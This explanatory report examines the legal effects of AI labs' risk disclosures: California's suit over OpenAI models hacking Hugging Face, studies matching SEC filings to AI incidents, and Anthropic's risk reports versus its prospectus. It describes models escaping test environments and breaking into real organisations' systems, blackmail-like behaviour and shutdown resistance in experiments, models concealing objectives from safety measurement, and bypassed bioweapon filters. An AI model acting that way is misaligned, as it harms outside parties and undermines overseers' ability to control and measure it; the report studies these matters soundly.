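| Buyer in a first share offering, over a forecast | No | Help under the older judge-made rule |
| User harmed by a chatbot | No | Help if it reached the user, but also prove that the lab knew |
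| Outsider harmed by a model | No | Show that the harm was foreseeable |
| State attorney general, over safety promises | No | Contradict the promises |

In an injury case, the injured person often has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger, or failed to warn users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A research paper can make either claim easier to prove. If a lab published a study showing that its model encourages delusions in long conversations, the lab could not plausibly say later that nobody could have known about the danger.

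The same paper would not necessarily count as a warning to users. Courts generally ask whether a warning was clear and likely to reach the person in danger. Few chatbot users read the system card, and a teenager in distress is particularly unlikely to. An on-screen message would be a better warning, but even a good warning may not excuse a design the company could have made safer.

A warning is an even weaker defense against claims by outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so no system card could have given it a fair chance to avoid the danger.

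One lab's research may also create legal problems for another. Anthropic's blackmail study tested models from several developers. Someone suing one of the other developers over similar behaviour could cite the study as evidence that the company should have known about the problem, even if it had done no research itself. This gives a lab some reason to publish faults that its competitors share.

### When a lab's own statements become evidence

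California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a government can use a company's warnings. The state's attorney general sued on November 16, 2026, accusing OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The suit followed an investigation that began after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, and its public assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments they could not break out of. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

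In a shareholder suit over a forecast, OpenAI might have used its decade of warnings in its defence. Here, those warnings instead help the state argue that the company understood the danger. But they would not be enough to support the deception charge, which depends on the company's assurances. A lab that published only its models' faults would be less exposed to that charge than one that also promised its safeguards were adequate.

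The state uses OpenAI's explanation of the incident against the company as well. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of its models until Hugging Face told it about the attack, which the state cites as a sign of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

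Publishing did not satisfy the investigators either. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. Investigators usually want the documents a company did not choose to publish, even if it has published a lot and feels that it has been transparent.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI defended itself by citing its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. OpenAI also said that every major lab had identified the same challenge. This defence may persuade a judge that OpenAI responded responsibly after July, but it does little to answer the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI presumably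 did too.

The court has not decided whether any of these allegations are true. The state wants an order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 alleged losses of control counted, the penalty could reach about $200,000 per defendant. If each misled user counted, it could be far higher.

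Other plaintiffs focus on what OpenAI knew. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of releasing a product they knew could harm consumers. Smalley also mentions several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later cited successive versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, to allege that the company had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and argued, among other things, that he had broken its terms of use.

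The Model Spec gives instructions and doesn't admit faults, but the case shows that a company publishing several versions of any document risks having outsiders compare them and ask why a safeguard disappeared. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders more generally that people may use its statements about AI risk against it.

### Whether companies respond by studying less

Meta is the closest precedent, although its most damaging research was internal. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked studies of how the company's products affected teenagers. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this referred only to girls who already had such issues. Dozens of states later sued the company over harm to young people, citing its internal research to argue that it had known about the harm.

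Secrecy made this research more damaging because plaintiffs could say both that Meta knew its products were harmful and that it kept this from the public. A lab that publishes a similar finding still gives plaintiffs evidence of what it knew, but they will find it much harder to accuse the lab of a cover-up. So publication has some legal value even outside securities law, if the company would have done the research anyway.

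But a company can avoid both accusations by not doing the research. In court filings that became public in November 2025, lawyers for US school districts alleged that Meta had abandoned a 2020 study called Project Mercury after it produced unwelcome results. People who stopped using Facebook for a week had reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

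Two months earlier, current and former Meta researchers had told Congress that after Haugen's leak, company lawyers began screening and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including the safety of young people.

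These accounts do not establish that lawsuits made Meta do less research. The number of approved studies doesn't settle this either, because lawyers could approve many harmless studies while discouraging the few that matter most. A list of the studies that researchers proposed before and after the leak, with the reasons for every refusal, would be better evidence.

AI labs have a stronger reason than Meta to keep testing, because they need to find faults to build models customers can rely on. But they can test for a fault without measuring how many people it harms. A lab worried about lawsuits might keep publishing failure rates from artificial tests but avoid studying its own users, because such studies would reveal more about actual harm and be more useful to someone suing it.

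## Whether disclosed risks match later incidents

A warning may help a company in court even if readers learn little from it about what is likely to go wrong. Researchers have compared warnings with what happened afterwards, first for cyberattacks and more recently for AI, to find out whether the warnings predict anything.

### Warnings about cyberattacks

*The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (Wang, Kannan and Ulmer, 2013) found that the wording of companies' security warnings was related to later breaches. A working version of the study (Wang, Rees and Kannan, 2009) covered 62 listed companies whose breaches the press had reported between 1997 and 2008, and 62 randomly chosen companies with no reported breach. The annual reports it examined contained 77 security warnings. Software grouped the warnings by vocabulary, and a simple model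 used the groups to predict which companies had a breach.

The model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing "breach" every time. Most warnings that used words for action, such as "implement" and "prevent", came from companies without a breach, while most that only named dangers, such as "disaster" and "interruption", came from companies that later had one. This may be because companies that describe precautions are more likely to have taken some.

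An investor could not have used this model to predict which company would be breached next, because breaches are much rarer in reality than in the sample. The model flagged 80% of the warnings that preceded a breach and 26% of the others. If it did equally well on 1,000 ordinary companies, ten of which were about to be breached, it would flag eight of those ten and about 257 of the other 990. Only about 3% of the flagged companies would have a breach.

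In October 2011 the SEC issued guidance on how companies should disclose cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that before the guidance, companies that warned about cyberattacks were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards this link was no longer statistically significant. The paper suggests that the guidance may have encouraged companies to warn regardless of how exposed they were. If every company warns, readers can't use the warnings to tell which companies are more vulnerable.

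Longer warnings were still related to later incidents, and other evidence suggests that a warning's content can be informative even when its presence is not. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, scored companies' warnings from 2007 to 2018 by how closely they resembled the earlier warnings of companies that hackers had recently attacked. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 93% higher chance of a future attack, so a 1% chance would become about 1.9%. Low-scoring companies tended to emphasise that their preventive measures were adequate, which fits the earlier finding about words for action. The study pools the years before and after the guidance, so it doesn't show whether wording was equally informative in both periods.

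By the late 2010s almost every company warned about cyber risks. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) examines the annual reports of 61 US companies that suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. In the year before the attack, 98% of the companies with a report for that year warned about cyber risks, but only 57% described what they were doing to reduce them. A quarter of the 61 companies never used the word "ransomware" in any report from 2018 to 2023. The study has no comparison group of companies that escaped attack, but warnings about cyber risks were so common among the victims that a warning alone could hardly have been a useful sign of danger.

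### Comparing AI incidents with filings

Allmendinger and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of disclosed AI risks with actual incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. They used AI models to sort both the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, fraud and security vulnerabilities, and checked the models' work against a human coder's.

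To test whether a company had warned about an incident, the researchers needed an annual report from before it and an annual or quarterly report from after it. This left 1,901 incidents. They sorted these into four categories by whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

| Category | Disclosed before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents | Example |
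|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) | Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) | Snapchat's chatbot posted a strange image of its own |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) | Meta's advertising systems collected data on under-18s |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) | Changes to Google Search cut traffic to Turkish news sites |

The first and last examples both involve Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024. Alphabet had warned in its annual report that January that its AI work might lead to "harmful content", among many other problems, so Gemini's threatening messages count as covered. The next annual report repeated the warning and added one unrelated item to the list. Google's search changes reduced traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Neither report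 mentioned this type of harm, so the incident counts as missed.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Filings disclosed the risk type, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, misleads people or has a security weakness. They did so for 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include mass disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power.

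Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the people harmed can cost the company money. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain, sue or leave, which turns the harm into a financial risk that investors care about. When public debate gets worse, individuals rarely have a claim. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers studied disclosures, not costs, so they cannot rule out that some of these harms were expensive and companies failed to mention them. A company that did not disclose the risk behind an incident did not necessarily break the law, since it only has to disclose risks that are material to the business as a whole.

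Company size may matter for the same reason. Tesla, whose business depends on its cars, had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before about 5% (8 of 150). In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no harm from AI.

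Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in their filings. When a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the warning unchanged after the incident or revised it only in general terms.

### What chance can explain

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 45% of incidents. This could mean that they foresaw almost half of the incidents, or only that they listed so many risks that some were bound to occur.

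Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among a company's incidents in a given year. They repeated this 1,000 times and each time counted how many incidents the company's warnings would have covered.

To see what this test can detect, suppose a company has warned only about inaccurate answers. In one year, its chatbot gives two inaccurate answers that cause harm, and its search engine harms two newspapers. The warning covers two of the four incidents, or 50%. Randomly reassigning the four risk types among the incidents leaves this figure unchanged, because two of them are always labeled "inaccurate answers". But each newspaper incident now gets that label half the time, although the warning covered neither in reality.

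In the real data, shuffling likewise left the overall rate at 45% but changed the rates for different kinds of harm:

| | Disclosed beforehand, after shuffling | Disclosed beforehand, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |
| System failures | 54% | 62% |
| Social system harms | 29% | 1% |

The overall rate is therefore not evidence of foresight. It can result from how many warnings a company has and its mix of incidents, and the shuffle hardly changes either. For the same reason, the match between the two 45% figures doesn't prove that companies lacked foresight.

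Disclosure rates do differ by kind of harm, however. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 1% of social system harms, compared with the 29% expected if the kind of harm made no difference. The gap also appears within individual companies. Microsoft had disclosed the relevant risk before 60% of its system failures and none of its social system harms.

### Why broader warnings may not be better ones

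The share of missed incidents, those whose risk type the company had not disclosed, fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The share fell because incidents with a disclosed risk type rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026, while the number of missed incidents stayed fairly stable at about 25 to 35 a quarter. A lower share is not necessarily an improvement, because a company could reduce its own share to zero by listing all 24 types of risk, whatever its products did.

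Companies mostly added the new warnings at about the same time. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times when a company began disclosing a type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies therefore seem to have responded more to public discussion of AI than to their own experience, as they may have done with cybersecurity after 2011. But many companies were adopting chatbots at the time and did face new risks.

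Many of the warnings were also very general. The researchers had two AI models compare a sample of 94 covered incidents with the matching warnings. One model judged that 46 warnings described the harm for the same kind of AI system, 43 described it only in general terms, and 5 did not describe it. For instance, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a general warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up. Tesla accounted for 26 of the 46 specific matches. Only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents in the sample had a specific match.

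If this sample is typical, companies had specifically warned of roughly 22% of all the incidents, about half the headline rate. The headline rate may still be the fairer measure of whether a company recognised a type of danger, since nobody can describe an accident in detail before it happens. But readers would learn little from most of the other warnings about which product is likely to fail, or how.

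### What companies disclose afterwards

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked whether investors could find an incident in a company's filings after it happened. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the twelve months after an incident.

The filings identified what had happened in four of the incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without properly describing the incident. For 278, the researchers found only general language about the same technology or the same kind of harm, and just 84 of those passages matched both. They found nothing relevant for the remaining 22.

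The exceptions mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow, a property website, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that had used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, and none of the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to a specific disclosure.

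Chincholikar and Chawla are careful not to accuse anyone of hiding incidents. Many were probably too small to matter to investors, and all were already public, since the database relies on media reports. The study also excluded blog posts, earnings calls and press releases. Its narrower finding is still important because somebody who read only the filings would learn that AI might cause harm, but almost never that it had.

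The researchers found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents than limited ones, but with only seven disclosures they could easily have missed a difference. The test could reliably detect one only if the disclosure rate for severe incidents was at least about seven times the rate for limited ones.

### What developers write about their own models

Model cards resemble the labs' own publications more than securities filings do. Developers use model cards to describe a model's purpose and limits. System cards are usually longer and cover more testing.

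*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 461,000 model cards that developers had posted on Hugging Face by July 2024. Only 14% had a section about risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates of others. In almost 53,000 cases, the developer had left the template's request for risk information in place, unanswered. Removing the duplicates left 2,672 cards, from which the researchers drew 2,863 distinct risks.

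One study compared the risks that developers disclosed with 869 real incidents and with 967 risks that academics and companies had described in AI risk research. Developers wrote most about bias, safety problems and the technical limits of their models, while the researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to people's autonomy. Both groups wrote relatively little about misinformation or malicious use, including fraud and manipulation.

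| | Main emphasis | Relation to recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' model cards | Bias, safety problems and technical limits | These risks account for over half of recorded harms |
| Research on AI risk | Governance, society and human autonomy | These risks account for fewer than 15% of incidents |
| Little discussed by either | Malicious use and misinformation | The largest share of incidents |

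The developers' warnings were therefore fairly relevant, and they matched the recorded incidents more closely than the researchers' warnings did. Rao and colleagues think that both groups neglect fraud and manipulation because these depend on what people choose to do with a model, which is hard to predict. Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how often it makes mistakes, but cannot test in the same way how scammers will use it.

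This comparison is weaker than a test of prediction because it shows how often each type of risk appears in each source, not whether the models whose cards mentioned bias later produced discriminatory results. The results also may not apply to frontier labs. Most developers on Hugging Face have no safety team, while Anthropic publishes entire reports about people who misuse Claude, and Google DeepMind's safety reports discuss attackers at length.

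### Why the filing studies leave out private labs

Neither filing study covers private labs, which do not file annual reports with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company that filed these reports. Among the private companies they left out, OpenAI had the most incidents, followed by TikTok and Anthropic. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents for the same reason.

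A share offering would not solve this problem quickly. The larger study includes only incidents that occur after a company's first annual report and before another periodic report, so it would still exclude earlier incidents at Anthropic after the company listed its shares.

Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors makes up 43% of all recorded incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match to filings. Misuse incidents often can't be matched because nobody knows which company's system the culprit used. The filing studies are therefore least informative about misuse, one of the main dangers the labs write about.

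### A test for the labs' own warnings

No published study seems to have compared the labs' papers, system cards and risk reports with later incidents in this way. Such a study would be feasible, because the labs date their publications and Allmendinger and colleagues have released their coding instructions for others to use.

Researchers would start by listing every warning the labs published over, say, two years, including those in documents that attracted no attention. For each warning they would record the date, model, kind of harm and kind of use. They should also list reassurances, such as a statement that a danger is very unlikely, because a later incident could contradict them.

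They would then decide what counts as a match, and publish the rule before looking at any incidents. The choice can greatly change the result. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched by 24 types of risk, 98% of social system harms had no matching warning in the filings. When they used seven broader groups, the figure fell to 58%, partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counted as a warning about damage to the news media. Chincholikar and Chawla set a good example by registering their main categories and calculations before producing the final results.

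A reasonable rule would count an incident as matching a disclosed risk if it involved the same kind of harm and the same kind of use, and happened within two years of the disclosure. For example, Anthropic found that models sometimes resorted to blackmail in artificial tests. It would be a match if a company's AI assistant later threatened an employee who planned to replace it, but not if a criminal used Claude to write extortion letters, although both involve blackmail. Without a fixed rule, people might be tempted to decide after the fact that some earlier paper had predicted the Hugging Face hack.

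The incidents should come from sources the labs do not control, such as public databases, court records and other companies' reports. Otherwise a lab that was unusually honest about its incidents would seem to have more of them. The people or AI models that judge whether an incident matches a disclosed risk should not know which lab is involved, and Claude should not be the only judge of Anthropic's record.

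The study would also need to count warnings that did not come true. Suppose it covers 10 models and 24 kinds of harm, which makes 240 combinations, with these invented results:

| | Incident followed | No incident followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab warned | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| The lab did not warn | 16 | 144 | 160 |

An incident followed 30% of the warnings, compared with 10% of the combinations the labs did not warn about. The labs had warned about 24 of the 40 combinations that led to an incident, or 60%. A lab could raise that 60% by warning about everything, but the gap between 30% and 10% would then disappear.

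Even a large gap could merely show that labs know which harms are common, since any lab can predict that some chatbot will invent a fact. To allow for this, researchers could repeatedly reassign the warnings to models at random, keeping the number of warnings about each kind of harm the same. If an incident still followed 22 of the 80 warnings on average, the labs would have shown little special knowledge of their own models, whereas an average of 14 would show a good deal. This shuffle can change the total number of successful warnings, so it tests foresight better than a shuffle within a single company and year.

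A good warning can prevent the incident it describes. After measuring covert actions by o3, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model to take far fewer of them. If no incident followed, the test would count their warning as a false alarm. Researchers should therefore record whether the lab reported a fix, and analyse warnings with a reported fix separately.

The test would also provide very little evidence about the worst dangers. If a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, five years without one would be likely whether the true figure was 1% or 0.1%. Outsiders have to judge the lab's evidence and reasoning about such risks directly. But a lab whose ordinary warnings had proved accurate would deserve somewhat more trust when it described dangers that nobody has yet seen.

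## Anthropic's risk reports compared with its share prospectus

In 2026 Anthropic described many of the same dangers to the public and to prospective investors. It published risk reports for the public in February and August. On October 26 it released its S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the US public. The S-1 includes a prospectus with a long section of risk factors.

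People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a misleading prospectus, but few readers of a risk report could sue over it. The risk of lawsuits might lead lawyers to make the prospectus vaguer than the risk reports about awkward facts. It might also lead them to make the prospectus franker, by insisting that the company disclose anything a shareholder could later accuse it of hiding.

### The two risk reports

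In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models in four areas. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by a model and from the production of known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons, which would take a better-equipped group to produce, "low" and added that it was very uncertain.

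For each area, Anthropic considered how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. It concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business lets it do useful things. A company is not the best judge of whether its existence benefits the world, and this part of the report is hard for outsiders to check.

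The August report is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. Its section on misalignment, which concerns models acting in ways that a reasonable person would clearly object to, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at scheming without leaving traces. If they were good at it, the lack of evidence of serious scheming would prove little. Mowshowitz pointed out in his commentary that Anthropic accepts this and concedes that many of its other claims would also fail if the first were false.

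Anthropic had also rewritten two of the thresholds in its safety policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, which suggests that they might have met the old one. Mowshowitz thought a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when it may soon be triggered.

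The August report includes a review by Anthropic's own model Mythos 5. The company gave an instance of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment left out or misrepresented anything. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for removing an informative incident when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not restore the incident.

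METR published outside reviews of two sections later in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

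### The prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. It was therefore already preparing to sell shares when it published the August report.

The public version of the S-1 has 335 pages. Risk factors fill 93 of them, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The risk factors contain 69,800 words, or about 30% of the document. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, compares this with 15,600 words of risk factors in Meta's prospectus and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

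A long risk section is weak evidence of candour. Judges have been less likely to reject long risk sections, so lawyers have reason to write them however much the company wants to reveal. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Many of the risks Anthropic lists are also ordinary commercial ones. For example, it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and would still owe much of this if its customers spent less.

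Other passages in the prospectus are much less ordinary. Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also wrote that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

### Five matters in the reports and the prospectus

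The table compares how the three documents treat five matters. "Not established" means that published accounts of a document do not show how it treats the matter, though the document may still cover it.

| Matter | February report | August report | S-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters | Not mentioned; Anthropic had overlooked these platforms | Mentioned with dates and numbers, as an event | Not established |
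| Estimate of misalignment risk | "Very low but not negligible", for a possible harm | Raised to "low" with reasons, for a possible harm | Rating not established; general warnings about possible harm |
| Unauthorised access to outside systems | Not mentioned; Anthropic had not yet found it | Incidents in cybersecurity tests mentioned, as events; level of detail not established | Four models mentioned and one intrusion described, as events |
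| Behaviour resembling blackmail | Not established | Not established | Mentioned in general terms, as an event |
| Models doing safety research | Heavy use in research and training, as a fact; sabotage as a possibility | Share of code and effect on research speed, as facts; sabotage as a possibility | "Large and growing share" of code and increasing use in safety research, as facts; harm as a possibility |

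The August report is most precise about the bioweapon filters, which should block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

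Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but people read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5 not having missed anything.

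Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed. It also corrected its February report, which had ignored these platforms, and now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low". The August report also describes how a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters.

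The closest known wording in the S-1 is a general statement about safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic told investors that attempts to get around its safeguards had succeeded and might succeed again, and that the safeguards "may fail to operate as intended". The quoted phrase presents failure as a possibility, although the filters had already failed to operate on contractor traffic for eleven months.

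If the S-1 contains nothing more about this, its wording resembles Facebook's, which described data misuse as a hypothetical risk after it had already happened. But Anthropic had described the failure publicly ten weeks earlier, and it found no clear misuse, so its lawyers could reasonably think the episode didn't matter much to investors.

The higher misalignment rating is harder to compare. Anthropic attributed it to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to Mythos 5's review, senior people had argued for both "low" and "very low". An investor would learn more from this disagreement than from the rating, because "low" is vague and the disagreement shows how uncertain the company was.

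It is unclear whether the S-1 mentions the rating or the dispute. Anthropic did tell investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is a serious admission because Anthropic's risk reports depend on such measurements, and it concerns the same weak point as the first claim in the August report.

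The S-1 is fairly specific about unauthorised access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first disclosed three incidents, nine days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. Anthropic had missed it in July because its first search left out some transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

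The fourth incident dates from January 2026, a month before the first risk report. Anthropic did not know about it then, and even a completely honest risk report can only cover what the company has noticed.

According to Mills, the S-1 covers all four models and describes one intrusion in some detail. A model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

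In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had emphasised different causes. It blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can harm outsiders while pursuing exactly the task it was given. But somebody who read only the reassurance might think that the models had behaved well and that a badly configured test was entirely to blame. It is not established whether the S-1 also mentions the two faults.

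Blackmail is the only subject on which the S-1 could alarm readers more than the underlying research would. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the models did this in fictional companies that researchers had designed to provoke it. An investor who didn't know that might think Claude had threatened a customer. It is unclear whether the S-1 explains the setting or reports how often the behaviour occurred.

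Anthropic acknowledges in all three documents that it relies on its models for its own research. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was working across research, training and security, sometimes without a human operator. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and the company estimated that its research was significantly faster as a result, though less than twice as fast. On a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2, an unreleased system, scored 62.8%.

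In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It warned that a misaligned model could undermine this work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Both risks are among the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic analysed in its risk reports, so it gave investors the same basic warning in fewer words. Anthropic does not establish in any of the three documents how much of the safety research its models do.

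The purpose of this automation looks quite different in the S-1, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the risk reports, rapid automated research is one of the main catastrophic threats. An investor who read only the S-1 could see automated research mainly as something the company has to achieve, while someone who read only the risk reports could miss how much the business depends on it.

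The S-1 is not clearly vaguer than the risk reports on these five matters. Anthropic gave investors concrete facts about the break-ins, which outsiders already knew about. The Ninth Circuit's decision on Facebook also gave Anthropic a legal reason to say that past events had happened.

### When candour is itself a risk factor

Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

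Anthropic's prospectus lists statements like those in its risk reports as a danger to the business, which would be odd if the reports gave the company strong protection. This weakens the idea that labs publish their faults mainly as legal cover. The warning is also realistic, since California cited OpenAI's past warnings about cyberattacks when it sued the company in November.

But the warning is not strong evidence of Anthropic's motives. Lawyers put almost anything that could go wrong into a risk section, and adding one more sentence has little downside for the company. It also offers some legal protection. If somebody sues Anthropic over a danger it had described and the share price falls, shareholders will find it harder to claim that they weren't warned. Legal protection therefore seems a better explanation for the S-1 than for the risk reports.

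The timing of the August report can support either view. A company that cared only about selling shares would be unlikely to choose that summer to announce that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months. But fear of lawsuits gives a company good reason to release bad news before it is listed. Skinner made a similar argument about early earnings warnings. Internal messages about the publication date might settle the question, but they are not public.

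### How readers have judged the prospectus

Mills calls the S-1 "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. In her view, no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes in its risk factors. She also notes that Anthropic acknowledged a conflict between staying ahead of competitors and keeping its safety work up to date.

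Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as a routine problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

The main sentence about extinction supports his complaint. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people inside Anthropic and to researchers, regulators and others. It presents the danger as depending on somebody building or running advanced AI without proper safeguards. The sentence has 61 words but no names, dates or figures, so it would score zero on Hope and colleagues' measure of specificity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has been much more direct elsewhere. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according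 to Nolan.

Mills and Mowshowitz may both be right, because the S-1 is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses but rather muted compared with what Anthropic's leaders say in public. Mowshowitz's criticism carries extra weight because he had welcomed the disclosures in the August risk report.

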